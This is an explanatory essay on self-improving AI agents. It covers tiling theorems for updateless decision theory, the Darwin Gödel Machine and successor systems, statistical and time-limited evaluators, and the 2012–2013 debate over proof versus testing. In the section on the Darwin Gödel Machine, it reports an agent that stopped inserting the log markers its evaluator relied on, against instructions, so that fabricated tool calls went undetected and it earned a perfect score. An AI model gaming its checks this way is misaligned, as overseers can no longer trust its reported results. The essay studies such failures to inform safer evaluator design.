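π\* = the policy π with the highest E_p(u | π\* = π)

In the button example, the agent chooses among four policies. Pressing green twice earns $10, pressing red twice earns $5, and the two mixed policies earn nothing, so the agent presses green twice whatever its value of q. Comparing whole policies takes much more computation, since an agent with 20 possible observations and 3 actions for each has 60 policy-points but about 3.5 billion policies.

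### Choosing the whole policy at once

The first theorem of Demski and colleagues is about UDT 1.1 and needs one assumption, Policy Fairness: two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. It follows that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

1. Take any self-modifying policy and call its effective policy e.
2. Since e contains no self-modifications, taking them out of e changes nothing. The effective policy of e is e itself.
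3. The original policy and e therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. So every self-modifying policy has an equally good rival without self-modification, and it can't be strictly better than all the policies of that kind.

Any theorem of this type needs a fairness assumption, because an environment could reward agents for rewriting themselves. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it can walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ rather than Python.

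Real environments are often unfair in this sense. A rewrite that halves the agent's electricity bill raises its utility without changing which action it takes in response to each observation. Policy Fairness excludes such cases, so the theorem does not cover the faster subroutines that a Gödel machine would search for. Like the theorem of Everitt and colleagues on realistic agents, the theorem also allows modifications that have the same expected utility as leaving the code unchanged.

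Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this theorem, because a UDT 1.1 agent makes all its decisions in one calculation. No earlier decision relies on a later one. So unlike an agent that chooses separately in each situation, a UDT 1.1 agent never has to trust a choice it can't predict, which is the kind of trust the Vingean principle requires.

### Choosing one action at a time

A UDT 1.0 agent with q = 0.2 wants to modify itself in the button game, so a theorem that UDT 1.0 agents have no reason to self-modify must exclude such games. The second theorem does this with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, judged separately, scores at least as high as the agent's own action in the same situation. The button game violates the assumption because pressing green twice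 is the better policy, but pressing green scores only $2 when judged separately, while pressing red scores $4.

Suppose Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, and the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action at the depot to every ordinary action. Policy Fairness implies that the agent's effective policy is exactly as good as its own policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's action at the depot, which is an ordinary action, scores at least as high as the self-modifying one. This contradicts the strict preference, so the agent cannot strictly prefer to modify itself at the depot when both conditions hold.

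This proof assumes most of what it should explain. The agent trusts its choices because Demski and colleagues stipulate that it regards them as good, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". In their third theorem, they try to derive this trust from what the agent knows about how it chooses.

### The chain of inequalities

Suppose the parcel agent assigns these expected utilities to the combinations of load and route:

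| | Cross the bridge | Take the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Load lightly | 8 | 6 |
| Load heavily | 3 | 7 |

The third theorem makes five assumptions about a UDT 1.0 agent:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** An edit changes exactly one policy-point, for a different observation, and the action it installs is not itself self-modifying.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Editing the code to force the detour is worth exactly as much as pretending to edit it, given that the agent takes the detour anyway.
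- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Suppose the agent knows only that its choice at the bridge will be the one that belongs to the best combination in the table, without knowing which one that is. Its best load must still have an expected utility at least as high as the best combination, which is 8 here.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the route that scores best on its own is also the route that belongs to the best combination.
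- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will do whatever the UDT 1.0 rule selects, though it need not know what that is.

Action Coordination replaces the broader assumption of the second theorem. If the agent gives light loading a probability of 0.9, crossing scores 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 and the detour scores 6.1. Crossing has the higher score on its own and also belongs to the best combination. At a probability of 0.5, the detour would score 6.5 and crossing 5.5, and the assumption would fail as it does with the buttons.

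Now take the self-modifying action from before, loading lightly and forcing the detour. The proof compares it with ordinary loading in seven steps:

| Step | What the agent evaluates | Expected utility | What justifies the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load lightly and edit the code to force the detour | 6 | The table |
| 2 | Load lightly and pretend to edit, given that it takes the detour | 6 | Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness |
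| 3 | The best ordinary load, given that it takes the detour | 7 | The best load is at least as good as any particular one |
| 4 | The best combination of load and route | 8 | The best route is at least as good as the detour |
| 5 | The best ordinary load, given that it takes whichever route belongs to the best combination | At least 8 | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| 6 | The best ordinary load, given that it takes whichever route scores best on its own | The same as step 5 | Action Coordination |
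| 7 | The best ordinary load, with nothing assumed about the route | The same as step 5 | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The expected utility never falls from one step to the next, so ordinary loading is worth at least as much as the edit. The same steps work for every edit that the assumptions allow. In symbols, for any self-modifying action m at an observation o,

E_p(u | π\*(o) = m) ≤ max E_p(u | π\*(o) = a)

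where the maximum is over the ordinary actions a.

Steps 5 to 7 refer to the agent's later choice only by description, so the agent never had to predict that it would cross the bridge. The Vingean principle requires this kind of reasoning.

An appendix gives an earlier version of the theorem, which requires the best route to stay the same whatever the agent learns about the load. The example violates this condition, because crossing is best with a light load and the detour is best with a heavy one. The main version covers the example because it requires agreement only about the best combination.

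### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

Step 5 requires a strong assumption. Suppose the agent has not finished working out which route belongs to the best combination, and gives crossing a probability of 0.6. Loading lightly is then worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2, and loading heavily is worth 4.6. Faith in Joint Argmax requires loading lightly to be worth 8. An edit that forces the agent to cross would be worth 8, so this agent strictly prefers the edit, even though its later self would have crossed anyway.

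Demski and colleagues compared the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent may not know its later action, but its estimate of the action's value must be as high as if it did. They considered this requirement close to a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumption also excludes agents that have no time to work out in advance what they will do, which are the agents that most need a theory of trust.

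The assumption that each edit changes only one policy-point is also very restrictive. "Take the detour at the flooded bridge" is such an edit, but a new evaluator or route planner would change the agent's action in a vast number of situations. Demski and colleagues expected they could weaken this assumption considerably, but not remove every limit on what an edit may do.

Each edit must also specify the action it installs, which excludes a common reason for self-modification: wanting to become a program whose actions the agent can't calculate. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* describes a fair environment that rewards an agent for performing the hamster dance. The agent is fairly sure of the steps, but another program performs them perfectly. If the agent could calculate the program's next move, it would copy that move without modifying itself. If it can't, it has a reason to turn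 itself into the program. An agent considering a faster successor is in much the same position.

In the proof, the agent also calculates expectations about its own expectations, and ordinary probability theory provides no consistent way to do that. Demski and colleagues suggested the self-referential probabilities of Christiano and his co-authors as a possible foundation, but no program can compute them.

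### When the prior itself is poor

To get a realistic theorem, Demski and colleagues wanted an agent with logical uncertainty, which they preferred to call computational uncertainty. They started from logical induction, which uses market prices as probabilities, but the early prices can be almost arbitrary. A UDT agent judges actions by its prior, so these early prices could bind it to commitments that make no sense.

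A variation on counterfactual mugging illustrates what they wanted instead. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent watches some demonstration tosses before the one that counts. Omega will give the agent $100 after tails if the agent would have paid $10 after heads, given the same demonstration. If h is the probability of heads, a policy of paying has an expected value of 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, which is positive when h is below 10/11. After eight heads in a row, h is 9/10 and the policy gains $1 on average. After ten, h is 11/12 and the policy loses about 83 cents on average, so UDT 1.1 refuses to pay, as if it had updated on the demonstration.

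In another version, Omega pays with a probability that depends on what the agent would have done after every possible demonstration. Refusing after ten heads would then reduce the agent's chance of getting $100 even when the demonstration has a different result. UDT 1.1 therefore pays regardless of which demonstration it has seen.

A UDT agent thus uses new information normally unless its choice affects what happens in situations where it would have learned something else. Demski and colleagues wanted an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way. It could then disregard its early prices in most cases and keep an earlier commitment only where doing so helps. They did not yet know how to get this behaviour from a logical inductor.

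When an agent learns by thinking, it is unclear what should count as an observation. One proposal replaces observations with the agent's whole state of belief, represented as a list of market prices, so a policy gives an action for every price list the market might reach. Updateless decision theory (UDT) then requires a probability for each price list, which the market alone does not provide.

Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction supplies the missing probabilities, following four rules:

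1. A statement that the market already prices keeps its price, rounded so that only finitely many price lists are possible on any day.
2. Given that the market will have a certain price list on a later day, every statement gets its price from that list.
3. Given price lists for several later days, every statement gets its price from the latest.
4. The price of each statement today equals the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by the probabilities of tomorrow's price lists.

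Suppose "the shortcut is safe" has a price of 0.60 today, and tomorrow's list will price it at either 0.90 or 0.40. By the fourth rule, today's list must give a probability of 0.4 to the price rising to 0.90, because 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.60. If the price rises to 0.90, the agent has observed an event it gave a probability of 0.4, and has updated on it as probability theory prescribes.

The rules also permit a useless solution. The agent could be certain that tomorrow's price list will be the same as today's, which satisfies the fourth rule for every statement. If the prices then changed, the agent would have given that change zero probability. Demski and colleagues therefore regarded the construction as incomplete. They suggested requiring expectations to add up, so that the expected value of two deliveries together is the sum of their separate expected values. Demski and Martín Soto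 had already combined UDT with logical induction in 2023, but the resulting version of UDT was poor and had no tiling theorem.

### Allowing an error of ε

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note on a personal website, takes a more direct approach and weakens the assumption behind step 5. Its author is probably Eduard Kapelko. On the site's home page, *Welcome to my digital garden!*, Ed mentions studying for a doctorate in mathematics and lists a paper on "cyclic ablation", the method Kapelko (2025) used in *Cyclic Ablation* to try to remove deceptive behaviour from a small language model. The note was online by June 2026 and shows no sign of peer review, so confidence in its results has to come from checking the proofs.

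The first of them is easy to check. Let the expected utility in step 5 fall short of the best combination by up to ε. The other four assumptions stay the same. Step 5 then gives "at least 8 − ε", and steps 6 and 7 carry this figure through unchanged, because both are exact equalities. The conclusion becomes

E_p(u | π\*(o) = m) ≤ max E_p(u | π\*(o) = a) + ε

The chain adds the error to the result without amplifying it. For the agent that gave crossing a probability of 0.6, ε is 8 − 7.2 = 0.8, which is how much it expected to gain by forcing itself to cross. To cover every edit, ε must be at least the largest shortfall over all pairs of observations.

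An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will modify itself for an expected gain of 0.001 as readily as for one of 5, so a small ε limits what the agent can expect to gain by modifying itself but does not stop it from doing so. This limit could still be useful if making an edit reduced the agent's utility. If every edit reduced it by 1 unit and ε were 0.8, no edit would be worth making.

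The rest of *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* argues that ε shrinks as the agent learns. It uses a 2023 model by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer of agents with limited computing power. In this model, an agent faces the same decision over many rounds and records what each choice earned. The paper claims that the average error over all rounds so far approaches zero. Similar errors in Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure would add to the total, but their averages would also approach zero.

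Even if these proofs are correct, a low average error doesn't rule out serious mistakes. Suppose the agent makes an error of size 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and every later power of 2. By round 1,048,576 it has made 21 errors and its average error per round is about 0.00002, but the errors never stop. The low average doesn't help an agent that accepts a ruinous edit in one of those rounds.

The learning results need further assumptions. One version requires the agent's actions at the bridge to be statistically independent of its actions at the depot. A version without this assumption guarantees stability only within a limited set of situations, which may not include the best one. In the most general version, the agent commits to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, while the share of rounds it spends on these experiments falls to zero.

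This exploration never requires an irreversible edit. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the agent can learn the value of forcing the detour by taking the detour. But it must also try combinations that no sensible agent would, such as burning the parcels, and an environment may not allow another round after that. Exploration also conflicts with the original chain, because an agent that sometimes acts to experiment does not always do what scores best. An earlier, related proof in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* has the same problem and fails if the agent takes exploratory steps.

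All of these results assume that the edited agent keeps the same market of beliefs. A successor with its own market would need a different argument, and *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lists this as an open question.

### Communication between versions

Demski's next attempt let the instances of a UDT agent communicate, an idea Scott Garrabrant suggested after a conference talk. This might help in cases like the two buttons. If the agent could leave a note in the first round saying that it had pressed green, its second self would compare $10 for green with nothing for red, so the first self could count on $10 without modifying anything. According to working notes by abramdemski (2025), the first informal proof sketch was wrong and several formal drafts followed. The result was the manuscript *Communication & Trust*, dated September 2025.

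Demski has since put less weight on perfecting decision theory, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS. The newer work models two logical inductors that update in the ordinary way, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. The problem is to determine when the first should trust the second. The March 2025 theorems don't address this, because they compare an agent only with later choices made from the same prior and utility function.

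## Testing a modification instead of proving it safe

An agent that can't prove a rewrite is an improvement can run the rewrite and measure the results. Suppose the parcel agent's current code delivers 70% of parcels on time. The agent tests a rewrite on 100 simulated deliveries and adopts it if at least 78 arrive on time. The agent doesn't have to trust anyone's proofs, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

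However, the agent can adopt a useless rewrite by chance. Code no better than the current version will score 78 or more in about 5% of trials, so an agent that tries 1,000 such rewrites will adopt about 50 of them. The practice deliveries may also leave out situations that matter.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their agents are Python programs that use a large language model to write and run code. An agent can rewrite its program but not the model, which stays frozen. The system starts with an archive of one agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. It then produces 80 more agents, each in five steps:

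1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's tests and suggests one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well. On the main benchmark, the strongest agents face 200.
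5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

If a parent solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that scores 50% and has nine children gets a weight of 0.050, and an agent that scores 20% and has none gets 0.047, so the two are almost equally likely to become parents. A low score reduces a child's chance of having offspring but doesn't keep it out of the archive. Twice in the best agent's lineage, a child scored lower than its parent, and a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have ended that lineage.

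Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part changed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent from the full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modify the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
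| The starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained tools for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and they made several attempts at a task and chose the best. Three runs of the full system on the 50 Polyglot tasks averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is small compared with the differences in the table. The archive made the largest difference, but letting improved agents write the modifications also helped.

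Some of the gains carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agent scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the gains with other models were only 1.3 and 1.2 points, which is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim of general improvement.

They chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. OpenAI later audited 138 of the tasks and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The rise from 20% to 50% therefore shows at most that the later agent did better than the earlier one on the same flawed tasks.

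The agents can't edit the tests, the formula for picking parents or the rule for joining the archive, so the evaluator is fixed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) counts the frozen model and the test feedback as outside resources rather than changeable parts of the agent. Zhang and colleagues wanted later systems to improve the selection process too, but suggested keeping an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

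### A perfect score without doing the task

Zhang and colleagues found a case in which an agent got round the fixed evaluator. When the language model's input was very long, it sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a report that all the tests had passed. The researchers ran the system for 150 iterations to see whether it could remove this fault.

The agent's code inserted markers in the log whenever the model used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call, and the agent lost points. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by detecting and deleting the imitated calls. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped inserting the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the evaluator could no longer detect them.

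The agents had not changed the evaluator's code, which Zhang and colleagues had hidden from them, but they could edit the code that produced its evidence. This kind of cheating became more frequent when the researchers left the checking code visible. Protecting an evaluator therefore means protecting its inputs too, as with the paperclip agent's camera.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high benchmark scores because Zhang and colleagues assumed that better programmers also write better modifications. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. When they weighted agents by how many tests each had taken, the correlation in the Darwin Gödel Machine was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 0 means no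 predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction.

Wang and colleagues' system pools an agent's test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its three children solve 4 of 10 each, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its three children solve 6 of 10 each. A's family has solved 18 of 40 tasks and B's 22 of 40, so the system is more likely to modify B next, although A itself solved more tasks than B. The pooled measure correlated with later success at 0.78 and 0.63, even though the researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant.

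Changes enter the tree of agents without having to pass a test. The system decides only which agent to modify or test next, and at the end it returns the agent most likely to be good given its test results. After 800 tests, its choice solved 34 of the 60 tasks, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's choice and 24 for the agent both systems started from. A lead of two tasks could easily be chance. The difference in computing time is clearer, at 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

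Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with the true value of this measure, rather than an estimate, could imitate a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score counts and that every trial can start again from the same conditions. Both assumptions are reasonable in a laboratory, where a ruinous modification ruins only one branch. But an agent that modifies itself while in use may have no earlier version to return to.

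### Systems that also change the judge or the modifier

In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), the best-scoring agent so far writes the next modification, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Like the two systems above, SICA relies on benchmarks from outside the agent.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further by letting part of the evaluator change. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a reviewer agent that gives a preliminary judgement on each Polyglot task and evolves together with the coding agent. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that this evolution happens in limited periods so that the standard doesn't shift constantly. The two agents could still drift towards approving the same bad habits, which is a reason to keep the full Polyglot test as a separate check. *Self Improvement via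 Fast Tree-search* itself uses a judge that compares agents in pairs and ranks them by their wins. Higher-ranked agents are more likely to become parents.

Two further systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, make the procedure that modifies agents editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). This could let an agent improve how it finds and writes changes. The evaluator becomes editable only if that procedure also decides which changes to keep.

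| System | How it uses test results | Can the evaluator change? |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Any child that can still edit code stays, and its score affects its chance of becoming a parent | No |
| SICA | The best-scoring agent writes the next change | No |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Families with good results get more modifications | No |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | A reviewer's judgement supplements the benchmark | The reviewer can, the benchmark can't |

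### An error budget

None of these rules puts a limit on the total risk of accepting a change that only looked better by chance. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, proposed an evaluator that does, the Statistical Gödel Machine. It runs the old and new versions under matching conditions and records the difference in score each time. If the average difference over n tests is m, and single differences can range from a to b, the evaluator calculates a lower bound on the true average:

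m − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

It accepts the change only if this bound is above zero. The chance of accepting a change that is really no better is then at most δ.

For a series of changes, the designers choose a total risk and divide it among the tests. If the total risk for 1,000 changes is 5%, each test is allowed a risk of 5%/1,000 = 0.005%. The total stays at or below 5% even if the errors share causes, whereas the survival formula (1 − p)^N holds only if they are independent. The total risk has to cover every change the agent tests, including those it rejects.

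Suppose each test is a task that a version either passes or fails, so the difference is −1, 0 or 1 and b − a is 2. If a change raises the success rate by 10 percentage points in the tests, the evaluator needs this many tasks to accept it:

| Changes that share a 5% risk | Risk per change | Tasks needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,981 |
| 1 billion | 0.000000005% | 4,744 |

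Being more cautious by lowering δ requires relatively few extra tasks, because the number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. But confirming a gain of 1 percentage point takes 100 times as many tasks as confirming a gain of 10. Since a success rate can't rise above 100%, 1,000 real improvements in a row would average at most 0.1 points each, and confirming a gain of that size takes nearly 20 million tasks. Wu and colleagues also describe a test that uses the observed variance and needs fewer tasks when the two versions usually get the same result.

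By this standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine's results are weak evidence. With 200 tasks and a risk of 0.005%, a single change must gain more than 31 points to pass, but the whole run of 80 modifications gained 30.

Wu and colleagues also tried splitting the budget unequally, using it only on changes that did well in a short first test and went on to a full one. In one experiment with image classifiers, they tested ten changes to the training settings and accepted one, which raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 runs. In another, the evaluator rejected a change that gained 2.9 points in the short test but lost 4 points in the full one. They did not test agents that rewrite their own code, and the evaluator never changed. Not all the budgets were strict, and one optimization experiment allowed a risk of 30% to 35%.

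Wu and colleagues' default method, as they describe it, fails to guarantee its limit on risk because its running score, W, carries over from one change to the next. W starts at 1. After each test, the evaluator multiplies W by 1 plus the difference in performance between the new and old versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It accepts a change once W reaches 1/δ, or 20 for a risk of 5%. Suppose a good change gains 0.1 on each of 32 tests. W rises to 1.1³² = 21.1, and the evaluator accepts the change. The next change loses 0.005 on each of 10 tests. W falls only to 20.1, so the evaluator accepts this change too, although it did worse on every test. Resetting W to 1 for each change would fix this, but each change would then need its own share of the 5% risk. If 1,000 changes shared that risk equally, W would have to reach 20,000 for each.

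### Situations unlike the tests

The guarantee covers the average score on tasks like those in the tests. Suppose one delivery in 10,000 involves a flooded bridge, and the rewrite drives into the water. An evaluator that tests 1,981 typical deliveries has an 82% chance of never including a flooded bridge. If one is included, the lost van counts only as one late parcel. A rewrite that gains 10 points elsewhere therefore passes and is better by the evaluator's measure, but the agent would lose about 100 vans in a million real deliveries.

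More tests of the same kind don't help if conditions change after the agent adopts the rewrite. Tests in a simulator without floods can't show how the rewrite will perform in a flood, however small δ is. The image experiment may contain a mild example, since the full test trained the classifiers for 120 rounds and the short one for only 50, and a setting that helps early in training may do harm later.

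Wu and colleagues assumed that the differences are independent and that the testing conditions stay stable. If these assumptions fail, their guarantees may not hold, although they said the guarantees "remain valid but conservative". For example, if the tasks come in groups of 10 near-copies, 2,000 tasks carry about as much information as 200, and the margin for error should be about three times as wide.

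Reusing tasks causes a similar problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that suggests improvements receives records of failures on the benchmark, along with the benchmark's private tests, so later agents could overfit to those tasks. Zhang and colleagues looked through the agents' code and found no memorized answers.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines when a self-modifying agent can still learn from a limited number of examples. This depends on the capacity of the family of rules available to the agent, which is the largest number of cases those rules can sort in every possible way. The rules "use the van for parcels under w kilograms", one for each w, have a capacity of 1. Any single parcel can be put in the van or left out by changing w, but no w puts a heavy parcel in the van and leaves out a lighter one. If the agent may add an exception for every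 past parcel, the capacity has no limit, and the agent can match its records perfectly without learning anything about the next parcel.

According to the paper, the agent keeps its ability to learn if and only if the capacity of every version it could reach stays below a single finite limit. The proposed evaluator therefore accepts a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. The cap may block a useful change, such as a move to a larger model that the agent could train properly once it had more data. It is also unclear how an agent would calculate the capacity of a program built around a large language model.

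### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits an evaluator that tries to cover every situation by analysing the code instead of running it on examples. According to the theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever burn a parcel. Given any program M, a program B could run M in a sealed simulation and burn a parcel if and only if M stops. The checker could then determine whether M stops by checking B, but Turing showed that no program can determine this for every M. Similarly, B could be an evaluator that judges well until M stops and approves everything from then on, so no checker can recognize every evaluator that will stay reliable.

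The theorem only rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program. An evaluator can get around this by rejecting any change it can't decide on. For example, it might accept only code in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of steps, and limit its analysis to an hour. It never has to approve a bad change, but it also rejects some good ones. An agent with such an evaluator has a reason to write changes that are easy to check, even if the resulting code runs more slowly.

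### A rewrite that depends on the verdict

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, applied this kind of argument to automated evaluators. In their basic model, a program is worth 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and is otherwise worth 0. The evaluator compares the present program, p, with a proposed replacement, q. It must always reach a verdict, and it should accept q exactly when q is worth more than p. Their first theorem says that no such evaluator exists:

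1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so it is worth 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs the evaluator on p and q. It can contain its own text in the same way as the one-line Python program.
3. If the evaluator accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is worth no more than p, so the evaluator has accepted a change that is not an improvement.
4. If the evaluator rejects q, then q outputs 1, and the evaluator has rejected an improvement.

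The second theorem covers an easier task, in which the evaluator receives the code that generates a list of proposals and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. The evaluator still fails on some lists. Suppose the first proposal is q, which outputs 0 if the evaluator picks q and 1 if it doesn't, and all the other proposals are p.

Making the evaluator random doesn't help either. If it tosses coins, always stops and is wrong at most a third of the time, a program could run it on every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict. That program would be the kind of evaluator the first theorem rules out. Hiding the evaluator's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. An agent that sees enough verdicts may also learn to predict the next one.

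Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. It adds a specific program that defeats the evaluator by predicting its verdict. The practical loss from rejecting q is small, because the agent could instead install a program that outputs 1. In this model, an evaluator that requires proof misses infinitely many improvements, but largely because p may be worthless for a reason nobody can prove, which is that it runs forever. A deadline removes that difficulty. The theorems also don't apply to evaluators that consult a person.

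### Running a successor inside the agent

The technique that lets q contain its own text can also help an agent judge itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang construct a program that runs its own source code inside a virtual machine to examine its behaviour before changing anything. They prove that no such program can decide in general whether a change is an improvement. They also prove that their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine in the rewrites it makes, so Schmidhuber's optimality theorem applies to it. Current language models fall short of this design. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think the evidence doesn't show that any model has complete access to a description of itself.

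An agent can simulate a proposed successor as well as itself. If it runs the successor for a fixed number of steps, it knows exactly what the successor will do in those steps, given the same inputs. This justifies trusting the successor for a short period, but the successor may behave differently one step later. Simulation is also impractical when the successor is much faster than the agent, as with the two chess programs.

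### Better scores from a worse agent

Moser and colleagues' third theorem shows that a time limit makes reliable evaluation possible. If the evaluator counts only what a program outputs within T steps and considers a finite list of proposals, it can run them all and pick one that scores higher than the present program. The program q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the evaluator to get the verdict. That takes more than T steps, so q would run out of time and score 0.

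The guarantee covers only the score within the limit, and a series of changes can raise that score while making the agent worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with a construction that, for 10 tasks, gives the following versions:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Score with the limit | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
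| After 2 changes | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 4 changes | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After 5 changes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each change makes one slow answer fast and another wrong. The evaluator correctly measures a higher score within the time limit each time, so it accepts all five changes, and the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. None of the versions tries to predict or deceive the evaluator. If late answers are useless, the agent has improved, so the example matters only when the time limit exists to save computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine also puts a strict time limit on each run, though nobody has reported this kind of decline there.

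Moser and colleagues recommend retesting the agent periodically with a longer limit. In the example, a long enough limit would give the original version 10 and the latest one 5. No one has yet established how fast the loss can grow between these tests if the proposals adapt to the schedule. The longer test helps only if the agent can still act on the result, for instance by restoring an earlier version from an archive.

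## Whether proof is the right standard

Yudkowsky wanted proof as well as tests because he thought a single bad self-modification could permanently warp an agent's goals. In 2012 he wrote that an AI might work if its builders had proved its self-modification stable, but that an attempt without any proofs was certain to fail. He added that choosing the right thing to prove matters more than proving it, because most goals that look plausible at first would be fatal even with a proof of stability.

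Yudkowsky was replying to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the builders had a proof and a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked it. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that all those people would miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so.

The two continued the argument in October 2013 with Muehlhauser, Jacob Steinhardt (then a graduate student), and Dario Amodei (who now heads the AI company Anthropic). Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of the meeting.

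### Which parts need a proof

Yudkowsky wanted rigour mainly in the code that chooses actions and approves changes, because an error there can alter everything the agent does later. When Amodei asked about a vision system that a company had trained without understanding its internal workings, Yudkowsky said he would be happy to put one in a Friendly AI if it used a well-understood learning algorithm and only formed beliefs. He was more nervous about a component that mutates policies and keeps whichever did best in simulation, and most nervous if those policies controlled self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 comes close to that last case, because it tests and keeps changes to the code it uses to modify itself.

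Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers prove some properties of the software, test other parts statistically and add spare hardware. Steinhardt objected that a rover's environment is simple because space contains so little. He thought an AI's more complex surroundings were a reason to rely less on formal guarantees and more on statistics.

Yudkowsky agreed that logic describes the outside world badly, but he wanted to prove theorems about the agent's reasoning rather than the world. The parcel agent would have only probabilities about the roads. A theorem about how it reasons with those probabilities would establish that rewrites don't each add a separate risk of error. He was not sure that anyone could prove even this, because exact probabilistic reasoning takes too much computation and the agent would have to approximate it.

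### The thousand-and-first trial

Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees when their assumptions held. Suppose somebody draws 1,001 parts at random from a barrel. If exactly one is faulty, it is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the first 1,000 are good and the last is faulty is at most 1 in 1,001. This limit applies only if the last draw is like the others. It does not apply if the first 1,000 parts run in a warm workshop and the last one runs in a freezer.

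He expected a self-improving AI to end up in conditions that its tests had not covered. Ten thousand trials in simulation and one in the real world are not 10,001 samples from the same distribution, and a much more capable agent will have options that none of the trials included. In his example, an AI that wants smiles can at first produce them only by making people happy, and every test shows that it does, but it stops doing so once it can manufacture smiley faces.

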